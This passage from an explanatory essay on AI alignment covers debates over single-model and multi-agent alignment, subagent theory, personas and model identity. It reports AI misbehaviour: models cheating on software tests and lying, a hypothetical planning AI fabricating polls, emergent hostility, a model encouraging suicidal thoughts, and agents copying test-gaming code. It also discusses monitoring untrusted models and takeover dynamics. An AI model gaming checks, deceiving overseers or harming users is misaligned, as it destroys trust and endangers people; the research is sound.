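where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely related they are. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, so r is close to 1, and a cell that dies to save two others passes the test (2 > 1). Between full siblings r is 1/2, and the same sacrifice only breaks even. Between strangers r is 0, so the rule never favours it. Most cells also have no lasting descendants of their own, and their genes survive only if the body reproduces. One of Ngo's readers made a similar point about animals and communities.

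Softmax's theory contains a reply, since it bases shared goals on mutual dependence and counts families, guilds and nations as examples, many of which unite unrelated people. Levin could add that shared genes are not enough, because cancer cells share nearly all their genes with the body and still break away. Both points are fair, but mutual dependence may be a weaker bond. A liver cell cannot live for long outside the body, whereas an AI that could do all human work might need people very little. Copies of one AI model resemble cells more closely because their weights are identical, so the analogy fits alignment among copies better than alignment between AI and people.

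Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution favored organisms whose cells cooperated, because those whose cells stopped cooperating early in life left fewer offspring. People cannot run this process on whole societies. Softmax's simulations could reproduce it on a small scale if what agents learn in games carries over to the real world.

The other difficulty is that organisms routinely kill their own cells. The fingers of a human embryo separate because the cells between them die, and an adult body disposes of billions of cells a day. By Kulveit's standard of kindness, a healthy body is a harsh superagent. Softmax says that an organism's goals are not a simple sum of its cells' goals, so the whole could flourish by harming its parts. A person therefore has good reason not to want to be part of a larger agent in the way a skin cell is part of a body.

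Shear answers that members of an organically aligned group should keep their individual identity. In a conversation published by the investment firm a16z, he also argued for AI that can refuse harmful requests. This makes the ideal more attractive, but it replaces the body with something more like a good family or team, and human groups have a much more mixed record than cells do. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay from Softmax, concedes that even multicellular life has produced disastrous cancers and that human societies have produced slavery and factory farming. It adds that groups of AI agents might learn to conceal their motives faster in an arms race. Agarwal replies that a world of many agents may be coming anyway, and that even a single dominant AI would have to deal with people and institutions. That is a good reason to study cooperation among AI agents, even if organisms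 turn out to be a poor guide.

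## The case for studying one AI and its developers

Research on groups of agents competes for people and money with research on making a single AI safe. When Kulveit's group announced its programme in 2022, it argued that the problems at different alignment interfaces probably strongly affect one another. For example, an AI that was very good at persuasion could change politics even if it did exactly what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that the interface between developers and a single AI matters far more than the rest.

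### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky called the interface between one AI and its developers "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal, and vastly qualitatively different" from every other. He expected a sufficiently capable AI to kill everyone unless its developers solved a technical problem for which nobody had a reasonable plan. Other interfaces can also be lethal. For example, one disloyal employee could sell a laboratory's code to a country that then builds the fatal system. But knowing how to prevent theft does not help anyone build an AI that is safe to run, and neither does knowing how to persuade governments, which he thought had no clue what was going on.

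Yudkowsky also suspected that people who understand the technical problem stay fairly quiet because they don't know how to make progress on it, so those still eager to enter the field tend not to understand it. He thought they work on something that looks easier, and that a diagram that draws all the interfaces alike lets them believe this work bears on the hard problem. He did not oppose AI governance work itself, which he thought might leave the world better placed to use an unexpected technical solution, but he wished people in governance would admit more openly that governance cannot work without one.

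The point about skills is persuasive for politics and security, since someone who can negotiate a good treaty probably cannot find out what goal a neural network has learned. It fits the Prague programme less well, because the projects in the announcement were hierarchical agency, self-unaligned people and ecosystems of AI services, none of which is governance research in the usual sense. A person's conflicting wishes are a problem even with one AI and one user. One defender of the programme replied that researchers who look only at developers and one AI work with a very simple idea of success, roughly "not losing right away". But developers with a better idea of success would still need to make a model pursue it, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could do.

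### Why one system might come first

Other arguments for starting with a single AI do not depend on Yudkowsky's pessimism. If developers cannot align any of the agents in a group, they have little hope of aligning the group. Suppose one AI writes a company's software and two others check it, each missing 30 per cent of sabotaged programs. If their misses are independent, 9 per cent of sabotaged programs get past both, but all of them may get through if the checkers share the writer's hidden goal. Checks between agents can therefore make a group safer than its members, but only if some members are trustworthy or at least have different goals.

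*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which uses such checks as a second line of defence. Google DeepMind would treat the model as an untrusted insider, limit its access and monitor what it does, in case the attempt to align it has failed. One of the paper's scenarios also shows how a misaligned AI could weaken the institutions around it. An AI helping to plan a city fabricates polls that show public support for its own layout and hides complaints, so that the layout will be adopted. Officials could commission their own polls, but only while they have sources of information other than the AI.

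The most capable system might also come to dominate the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a world with several superintelligent systems could be unstable. The argument depends on whether a lead tends to grow. Suppose one AI controls a tenth of the world's computing power. If its computing power doubles every three months and everyone else's doubles every six, it will control half after about 19 months, and its goals will then matter more than any arrangement among the rest. If everyone's computing power grows at the same rate, its share stays at a tenth.

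A more practical argument is that developers can test and retrain a model, but nobody can rerun a society. Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. The paper leaves them out because each often needs its own approach and because they are "much harder for an AI developer to address", often requiring new norms or institutions. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues hold that examining the model is enough, at least for specific inputs.

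This follows largely from how Shah and colleagues define misalignment. A model is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse, meaning factors that the AI could in principle predict. If a chatbot praises an argument because the user likes it, the reason lies in the model or its training, and researchers may be able to detect it in the model's internal activity. If the chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason lies outside the model, and the harm counts as a mistake. Harms that depend on the model's surroundings therefore fall into other categories by definition. This division of labour is sensible for a company that controls its models but not the world, though it does not show that structural harms are smaller. Shah and colleagues also expect many real cases to mix the categories.

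Work on single models also gives researchers feedback, and some of them now report progress. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning showed worrying signs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. But Leike thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He and Yudkowsky both concentrate on the interface between one AI and its developers, but they disagree about how difficult it is. If Leike is right, Yudkowsky has less reason to put this interface first, because more of the remaining danger may lie at the interfaces Yudkowsky would leave until later.

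### Whether the wider problems can wait

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues for waiting. It responds to a warning by Kulveit and colleagues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI trying to seize power. According to the essay, the convincing versions of this story involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those. The leaders of a few states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where their policies were heading, and would have selfish reasons to change course.

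The essay also argues that work on preventing a sudden takeover is urgent because a takeover could leave no chance to respond. A gradual loss of influence, by contrast, would become easier to study as it happened, and people could use powerful AI to help reverse it. The essay adds that a world of slightly misaligned AI might not last. Millions of AIs would be working on alignment at high speed, and they would be either aligned enough to keep improving it or misaligned enough to pose the usual danger. It acknowledges that an intermediate state might persist, for instance if AIs neither sabotaged this work nor cared whether it succeeded.

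*Also very rough response*, a reply to the essay, objects that much depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, the risk remains even without misalignment. The risk disappears if an aligned AI carries out the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, but that is a far more demanding target than any laboratory's current one. The case for waiting is therefore strongest if the first kind of alignment is enough to produce AI advisers whose advice people will listen to and can act on together. One of Kulveit's co-authors doubted this, because even people with perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate.

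### Kulveit's reply to Yudkowsky

Kulveit thought his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over continuity. He read Yudkowsky as imagining a sharp boundary between weak systems, which can neither kill everyone nor help with alignment, and strong systems, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit expected change to be mostly continuous. He accepted that gradual changes sometimes produce sudden ones, but thought people can often see these coming, and could slow down in time if they had some ability to inspect and oversee AI.

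He developed the idea in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), which compares a true step with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. A slope has systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but does it badly. If change is continuous, a model will not go from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in one training step, so developers who constantly test for deception during training should find a clumsy deceiver first. They could then try remedies on it and show others convincing evidence of the danger. They would probably have more than one attempt at alignment, and might use each aligned system to help align a slightly stronger successor.

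Kulveit understood Yudkowsky's main hope to be that the leading team would build an aligned AI, gain a decisive advantage and stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He called this implausible and dangerous. He thought that with gradual progress, the strongest AI would be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would resist a takeover. No single AI can kill everyone at present, and he would rather keep it that way than build one that could but is too kind to do it. That requires what he called ecosystem alignment, including enough coordination to prevent superintelligent agents with unlimited aims from forming. He hoped that mathematics could help, as he thought the theory of nuclear deterrence had helped to prevent nuclear war.

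Politics would also be unfamiliar by the time AI became dangerous. Before AI could replace people altogether, companies and states might already have moved important parts of their thinking to AI, and society would be trying to influence how laboratories aligned it. A plan designed for today's politics could therefore fail. Continuity connects to hierarchical agency because, in this scenario, existing superagents such as companies and states survive into the dangerous period and gain new abilities.

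Kulveit did not think continuity makes AI safe, and he thought some problems might get harder. Even if developers aligned individual human-level systems almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless, with no idea what was happening in the world. He conceded that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions. He also thought Yudkowsky's way of thinking had been good at revealing problems but less useful for solving them.

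### What continuity leaves open

One reader complained that the word covers several assumptions, some of which could be true while others are false. Progress could be slow even though a small change to a model sometimes alters its behaviour completely. It could also be slow without ever producing a model both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help with alignment. Kulveit agreed that the assumptions are separate in principle, but observed that people who accept one usually accept the others. This may explain how researchers divide into camps, but it is not a reason to think the assumptions are all true.

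The order in which an AI's abilities appear matters as much as how smoothly they improve. Suppose its ability rises steadily on a scale from 0 to 100, and at 60 it could kill everyone. Developers have a chance to use it for something decisive for safety if it can do that at 50, but not if it can do so only at 70, however smooth the rise. Speed matters too, since going from 50 to 60 takes ten months at one point a month but ten hours at one point an hour. Another critic imagined a new algorithm that reached a preschooler's level after a day of training and superintelligence after two. The critic expected this to take a year or two in reality, but thought even that was too short to solve hard safety problems and that competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit answered that careful developers would stop at about the human level, perhaps because a small disaster had already frightened them.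 Another reader replied that the AI might hide its progress.

The critic who imagined the fast algorithm also doubted that the world could keep every individual AI too weak to kill everyone. Defenders would have to deal with plagues, attacks on power grids, attempts to trick countries into nuclear war and much else. They would also have to obey laws and could not fully trust their own AI, while a rogue AI would have neither handicap. The critic thought people could probably survive one failed defence in most cases, but not two or three. With ten threats and an independent 90 per cent chance of each defence holding, at least two would fail about 26 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but Kulveit's plan does need most defences to work.

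Continuity may not be what divides the two sides. A reader who shared Yudkowsky's reaction to the announcement said continuity was not the reason, and guessed that it was not Yudkowsky's either. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* discusses the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, and notes that they still think AI cannot be aligned even if progress is gradual. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity and rely on it to test their methods as models improve, yet they focus on individual models. So a researcher can accept continuity without adopting the ecosystem view, and Yudkowsky's pessimism does not depend on a sudden jump. Kulveit's reply works better against the hope that one team will take control than against the claim that aligning one AI is the hardest part.

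### The questions in dispute

Evidence can bear more directly on the more specific disagreements that remain. One is whether a single model contains several agents. If it does, the interface that Yudkowsky considers most important already involves a group, and a theory of superagents might help there too. Otherwise, the theory applies mainly to what happens around the model.

Another question is whether a group of aligned agents will itself be aligned. Researchers who expect so can treat groups as a later engineering task. Anthropic observed in 2026 that the vast majority of AI safety research has studied single agents, so it is largely unknown whether agents remain safe when they work together as an organisation.

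The two sides also disagree about whether aligning AI can be a separate task from aligning the institutions that build and use it. Shah and colleagues separate the two because a developer can do more about its models than about the world. Kulveit expects companies and states to influence what the models are aligned to, which would make the two tasks hard to keep separate.

It is also unclear whether the wider framing yields usable research. Even if firms, states and groups of AI systems matter as much as Kulveit believes, they might still offer researchers no tractable problem. Some critics have similar doubts about complexity science as a whole. Yudkowsky suspects that people choose this work because it is easier, but his suspicion would be much less convincing if the work produced methods that reduced the danger from a single AI.

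## Is one neural network usefully described as several agents?

Kulveit describes a trained model as a collection of "smaller AIs" that track different aims. One part might track helpfulness and another harm avoidance, and the whole changes as the parts interact. By Dennett's test, this description is useful only if it helps us predict something we would miss by treating the network as one agent.

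Lee and colleagues, whose result on random ballots bears on Ngo's theory, have done the most to formalize the idea that one network contains several agents. Their theorems concern what subagents could gain by combining, but they did not look for subagents in a real model. The evidence on real models comes from separate research into the characters that language models play, how they reason and what they identify as.

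### When every member gains

In Lee and colleagues' model, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, such as the words a language model might produce next. As in active inference, the distribution represents what the agent wants as well as what it expects. A group forms its own distribution by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the members' distributions, each raised to a weight, and rescales the result to sum to one:

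P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × ... × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where P(o) is the group's probability for outcome o, the weights β₁ to βₙ sum to one, and Z does the rescaling. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the agent itself gave to it. The welfare gap for agent i is

(average of ln Pᵢ under P) − (average of ln Pᵢ under Pᵢ).

An agent gains by joining a group if it does better when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow the agent's own.

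Suppose two subagents with equal weights determine whether a model answers a request or refuses it. One gives answering a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.6. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.693 for answering and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.283 for refusing, or about 0.71 and 0.29 after rescaling to sum to 1. If an agent's utility for an outcome is the log of the probability it gives that outcome, moving from its own distribution to the combined one lowers the first agent's expected utility by about 0.125 and raises the second's by about 0.045. Suppose the model can also ask the user a question. Both agents give answering a probability of 0.90, but one prefers a question to a refusal and the other prefers the reverse. Each agent then gains about 0.006.

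| Agent | Pool | Welfare alone | Welfare in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.71, 0.29) | −0.5004 | −0.6250 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.71, 0.29) | −0.6730 | −0.6284 |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.908, 0.046, 0.046) | −0.3862 | −0.3806 |
| (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) | (0.908, 0.046, 0.046) | −0.3862 | −0.3806 |

Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, two agents who disagree can never form a group that benefits one without hurting the other. The group's probability for each outcome always lies between theirs, so at least one agent's favourite outcome becomes less likely. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, because multiplying the agents' probabilities lowers the outcomes they disagree on. If the agents give asking a question probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03, the combined value is √(0.07 × 0.03) = 0.046, which is less than the average of 0.05. Refusing also falls below its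 average, and after rescaling, the probability that both options lose goes to the outcome both agents like best.

Linear pooling, which averages the distributions, lacks this effect. In the three-outcome example it gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and both agents' welfare falls to about −0.403. Linear pooling is equivalent to choosing a member by random ballot, so the earlier impossibility result applies. The proof uses the standard fact that when outcomes follow an agent's distribution, no other distribution has a better average log score. The weighted sum of the members' gains from a linear pool therefore cannot exceed zero.

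Even with logarithmic pooling, for some sets of agents no choice of positive weights makes all of them better off. But if a group does benefit every member, any distribution close enough to the group's own also splits into members who all gain.

### Splitting an agent further

The model meets the first of Kulveit's three requirements because a group and its members are the same type of object, so a member can itself be a group. Replacing an agent with a subgroup leaves the whole group's distribution unchanged if the subgroup's pooled distribution matches the agent's and its members' weights add up to the agent's weight. Under these conditions, a trade association would behave the same whether a firm joined as one member or as several departments.

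Lee and colleagues prove, however, that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. The agent with the distribution (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), which gained about 0.006, could be an equal pool of a confident part, at (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), and a doubtful one, at about (0.71, 0.21, 0.08). In the larger group, the doubtful part gains about 0.27 and the confident part loses about as much. Kulveit's question about kindness to subagents therefore arises again at each level, and a good answer at one level does not carry over to the next.

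### Is log probability a measure of welfare?

All of these results depend on treating log probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues rewrite the welfare gap as

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H measures how uncertain a distribution is, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the group's distribution is from the agent's. In the three-outcome example, this is 0.386 − 0.372 − 0.008 = 0.006. KL is never negative, so an agent can gain only from a group that is more certain than it is.

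This measure of welfare cannot express a liking for variety, which is strange. Suppose a person eats bread on 80 per cent of days and rice on the other 20 per cent, and likes it that way. Their average log score is −0.500. If they ate bread every day it would be −0.223, so the measure implies that they would be better off without the rice. An agent could also raise its welfare without any group, by always choosing its favourite outcome, so doing better than one's own distribution is a fairly weak requirement.

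Lee and colleagues justify the measure by noting that training adjusts a language model to give the highest possible log probability to text that people have written. They therefore take log probability to be the utility that the network implicitly maximises. But training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit text from outside, whereas in the welfare gap an agent's probabilities stay fixed and the group produces the outcomes. Training also scores the network as a whole rather than its parts, and later stages often use reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than matching a text. Finally, a model given half of a detective novel will assign a high probability to a murder, but that is hardly a reason to say that it prefers one.

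The measure is easier to defend as a simplification. It makes the model solvable, and it fits the architecture of most networks, which add up scores for each possible output and convert the totals into probabilities. If several parts of a network contribute to those scores, adding their contributions amounts to logarithmic pooling.

### Whether the theory can find subagents

The same generality makes the theory hard to apply to a real network. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution splits into any number of distinct components. Suppose a model outputs yes half the time and no the other half. It could be an equal pool of two subagents with yes and no probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), or of a milder pair at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). It could also be a single undecided agent, since all three would produce the same outputs.

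Requiring every member to gain rules out some of these splits but can still leave more than one. In the three-outcome example, agents at (0.903, 0.064, 0.033) and (0.903, 0.033, 0.064) produce the same pool as the original pair, and both also gain from pooling. So a researcher could not identify a network's subagents from its output probabilities alone, even if they knew those probabilities exactly.

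Lee and colleagues accept this limit. They describe the theory as a baseline and say its components need not correspond to any circuit or character in a trained model. If researchers found the components by other means, the theorems would constrain how those components combine. Finding them would require evidence from inside the network, such as a part that contributes to the scores in a consistent direction across many situations.

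### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, can make it easier to bring out the opposite trait, often through role-play. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games. In their analysis, Luigi is a benevolent component of the model, and Waluigi is a component whose log probabilities tend to be low where Luigi's are high.

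Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ while the model's log probabilities change by no more than ε overall. Let s be the spread of Luigi's log probabilities and c the size of their negative covariance with Waluigi's. If Waluigi is the only component opposed to Luigi, and nothing that favours Luigi loses weight, then for small changes

increase in Waluigi's weight ≥ (δs² − εs)/c.

With s = 1, c = 0.5, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.04, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.12. Luigi's extra weight shifts the model's behaviour by 0.10, but the limit is 0.04, so Waluigi's extra weight must offset at least 0.06. A unit of Waluigi's weight shifts behaviour half as much as a unit of Luigi's, in the opposite direction, so offsetting 0.06 takes 0.12.

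The paper's condition is slightly too strict. It requires that no component except Waluigi loses weight, but the weights must sum to one, so Luigi and Waluigi can't both gain unless another component loses weight. The result still holds if that weight comes from components that neither favour nor oppose Luigi. In the example, a component with no preferences would lose 0.22. If a second helpful component lost weight instead, that loss could offset Luigi's gain, and Waluigi would not need to grow.

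A more serious problem is the assumption that Luigi's weight rises a lot while behaviour barely changes. Developers often penalise large departures from the original model to preserve its abilities. But they could produce the same change in behaviour by raising Luigi's weight by 0.04, at the expense of the neutral component, and leaving Waluigi's weight unchanged. The theorem shows that a Waluigi effect could occur in a pool of subagents, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce the larger rise in Luigi's weight that it assumes.

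A second theorem supports deliberately bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it. Suppose a model produces some bad outcome with probability 0.100, and developers can lower this only by reweighting its existing components. If those components capture 60 per cent of the ideal direction of change, the best update of size ε = 0.1 lowers the probability to about 0.082. If an explicit Waluigi supplies the missing part of that direction, an update of the same size lowers it to about 0.070. The advantage disappears if Waluigi adds no new direction, or only one unrelated to the bad outcome.

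The theorem's comparison covers only the step that suppresses Waluigi. It leaves out the earlier step of bringing Waluigi out, which also changes the model, presumably for the worse. Ordinary training can also adjust a network's weights in a vast number of directions, so it may be able to reach the missing direction without a Waluigi. Lee and colleagues report no experiment that tests either theorem.

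The nearest practical method is inoculation prompting, in which developers deliberately bring out an unwanted trait during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the training examples began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English if the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. The method had similar success with a more worrying problem, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express hostility to people. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced the hostility afterwards. In another 2025 paper with the same main title, the more a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training,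 the less of it the model tended to show after training with that prompt.

This resembles the strategy in the theorem, except that no one suppresses the trait in a second step. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model as a whole. The trait does not vanish, since telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out the wider hostility. The results support the idea that deliberately eliciting a trait can help to control it, but they do not test the claim about subagents.

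### Characters inside a model

Emergent misalignment is also one of the better reasons to think that networks contain something like characters. Insecure code has no obvious link to hostility, except that a person who secretly writes it is more likely to be hostile. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, because predicting human writing requires it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and insecure code that nobody asked for suggests that the Assistant is malicious.

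Studies of models' internal activity fit this account. In a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, other researchers found a pattern of activity that was also strong when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control character traits. One of these, for evil, breaks down into finer patterns for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from human text may be easier for researchers to recognise, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

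A whole character is closer to being an agent than a trait such as a tendency to flatter, which has no beliefs or plans. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to answer the same questions in 275 roles, including a lawyer, a jester and a hive, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The main dimension ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was near the professional end. In two of the models, the second dimension ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers.

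Lu and colleagues also found that training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. Models stayed close to it when users asked for help with code, but drifted away in emotional conversations or when asked about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, a Llama model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range along the main dimension prevented this. In general, the method reduced harmful behaviour without making the models less capable.

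In these results, the model is more like one actor playing different roles than a group of separate agents. Each role corresponds to a position in a continuous space, and the model moves between positions. It can take on the role of a pirate without having already contained a separate pirate agent. A model can also represent several characters at once, as it must to continue a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same job. It is natural to predict the colleagues' behaviour from their beliefs and conflicting goals, but they are not competing for control of the network.

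There may still be two agents at different levels. Some researchers suspect that the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because this serves them. Others compare the network to an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the first case, a developer could give the Assistant excellent values and still have a second agent to align, which would be hierarchical agency inside one model. In the second, aligning the Assistant would be most of the task. Marks and colleagues find their model of personas useful but are unsure how complete it is. The drift that Lu and colleagues observed does not settle which view is right, because a network with no goals could also drift out of character.

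### Arguments within a chain of thought

Better evidence for several agents at once might come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models without the same training. On 8,262 problems, the reasoning models asked and answered their own questions far more often and shifted between viewpoints more often. In one chemistry problem, an AI judge identified five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical checker. The related model reasoned in a single voice and got the answer wrong.

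Kim and colleagues then intervened in a smaller reasoning model. They found a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles like making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while weakening the pattern lowered it to 23.8 per cent. In another experiment, the reasoning of a model with 3 billion weights became more conversational even though the model was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Small models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than those first trained on monologues. In one case, the dialogue-trained models reached 40 per cent accuracy while the monologue-trained models levelled off at around 18 per cent.

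The conversational style appears to help, but this does not mean that several agents are taking part. Kim and colleagues tested their AI judge on transcripts of human debates. In debates with two speakers, it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person. All the debates had at least two participants, so the test does not show how often the judge would find several voices in one person's notes. The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what the network is doing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when models trained by reinforcement learning rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20 per cent of the time.

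The experiment with surprise avoids the second problem because it changes the network's activity directly. But a single reasoner would also improve by stopping more often to say "wait" and check the last step, and the intervention did make the model check its results more. Randomly chosen conversational patterns helped much less than surprise did, though about 4 percentage points more than patterns unrelated to conversation. This is modest support for the idea that conversation plays a special role.

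The voices also differ from the subagents that matter most for alignment. They have different styles and kinds of expertise, but training rewarded all of them for correct answers. An observer can predict what the sceptical checker will do without attributing to it a goal that the others lack. The voices also did not learn to settle their differences in Kim and colleagues' training experiment, where conflict increased but reconciliation hardly did. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. The answer may not matter for designing better reasoning models, but it matters for Ngo's theory, because bargaining requires parties that want different things.

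### What a model takes itself to be

A language model also raises the question of where one agent ends. Thousands of copies can run at once from the same weights, and each conversation is separate. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues argued that a model could viably identify with the single conversation (the instance), its weights, or the character that appears across conversations.

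Kulveit and others followed this up by giving each model a description of its identity and asking it to rate, from −2 to +2, how it would feel about switching to each of several other identities. Across 15 models from six companies, descriptions based on the weights or the character averaged about +0.6. One that consisted mostly of rules for behaviour scored −0.96, and one with built-in contradictions scored −1.72. A reworded version of the weights description scored almost the same as the original, so the models were responding to the content and not the phrasing.

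In a second experiment, 13 models rated six coherent identities. The list now included all the running copies together, the whole family of models across versions, and the model combined with its tools and memory. Models usually preferred to keep whichever of these identities they had been given, in 75 to 96 per cent of trials depending on the identity. Models told only their name and that they were an AI assistant preferred to switch 84 per cent of the time, and 11 of the 13 rated the character highest. Depending on the model, the appeal of the identity on offer explained 22 to 55 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the identity the model already had explained 15 to 55 per cent.

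The models differed most on the identity of a collective of copies. GPT-4o was fairly favourable to it, while GPT-5.2 never chose to keep it when it had that identity. Kulveit suspects that developers have trained newer models to avoid strange personas that spread between users, and that this training has made the models averse to collective identities in general. He regrets this because he expects that AIs that identify with larger wholes could be part of a good outcome.

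These experiments show that a detailed description of identity in a model's instructions can change what the model describes as itself. This poses a problem for any theory in which a network's subagents are a fixed set. But the ratings are self-reports, and companies train their models in how to talk about themselves. When the experiments varied how much agency the description attributed to the model, most models preferred the cautious claim that their dispositions work like preferences, which is close to what several companies' guidelines recommend. A model could also prefer to call itself a collective without acting any differently, so comparing models' actions would be more informative. For example, an experiment could test whether a model that identifies with all its copies will accept a worse result in its own conversation so that another copy does better.

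### Are human minds made of agents?

Kulveit expects the first AI with general human-level ability to be a composite in roughly the way a human mind is. One reader objected that a human mind is a poor example. The reader said that the idea that minds consist of agents is far more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists, and that describing a person that way is possible but not very useful. The reader expected the same to be true of advanced AI systems, whose separate components would not be much like agents.

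A former researcher in computational neuroscience expanded on this point in another discussion, arguing that making a plan takes most of the brain's higher regions working together, so a person can pursue only one plan at a time. On this view, different goals take turns directing this single planner. They compete for it in parallel, through learned associations with reward rather than plans of their own. For example, someone may habitually close a website when an argument starts because doing so has felt better in the past, without having a subagent that plans to avoid conflict.

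Other participants replied that self-deception looks a lot like scheming, since people often seek status while sincerely believing they are doing something else. One participant described lying awake while some motives resisted sleep because it would bring tomorrow sooner and others wanted sleep so that tomorrow would go well. The neuroscientist answered that in such cases the whole person briefly plans for one goal, against the person they will be a few minutes later. On this account, there is conflict over time but only ever one planner. An essay quoted in the discussion gives the example of someone who wants both to save money and to eat pizza, and is tempted to order quickly so as not to notice the price.

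This disagreement is partly about how much a part must do to count as an agent. Dennett's test is lenient, and "the part of me that wants pizza" probably passes it, since the description does predict some behaviour. If an agent also has to model the other agents and plan around them, most human drives probably don't qualify. Kulveit could accept the lenient standard for many purposes, including the Saturday example, where the parts only need to have preferences. Ngo needs something closer to the stricter standard, since his subagents bid, vote and make deals.

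From what researchers know so far, language models resemble the neuroscientist's picture more than Ngo's. A model produces one stream of text, its character can change during a conversation, and many internal patterns influence each word but show no sign of planning. If that is right, the practical task is to keep the model in the right character, as Lu and colleagues tried to do, and a theory of bargaining between subagents would add little. To support Ngo's picture, researchers would have to find two parts of one network that pursue different outcomes and respond to each other's influence, for instance one that withholds information when another would use it. A subnetwork that acts to protect itself, which Steinhardt suggested might be possible, would be a simpler case. No published experiment appears to have found either.

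## Do groups of aligned AI agents stay aligned?

Companies increasingly assign several AI agents to one project. The agents are often copies of one model that its developer has tested mostly as a single agent. When such a group misbehaves, the group setting is the cause only if a single agent would have behaved better on the same task. Experiments on groups therefore need a single-agent comparison, and some of the best-known results lack one.

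### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) made this comparison in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, with designs fixed in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. For example, if a test wrongly expects an adding function to return 5 for 2 + 2, an agent can cheat by inserting a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

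Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven per cent of these agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could look up their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Other models also cheated more after seeing a single accepted cheat. The rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

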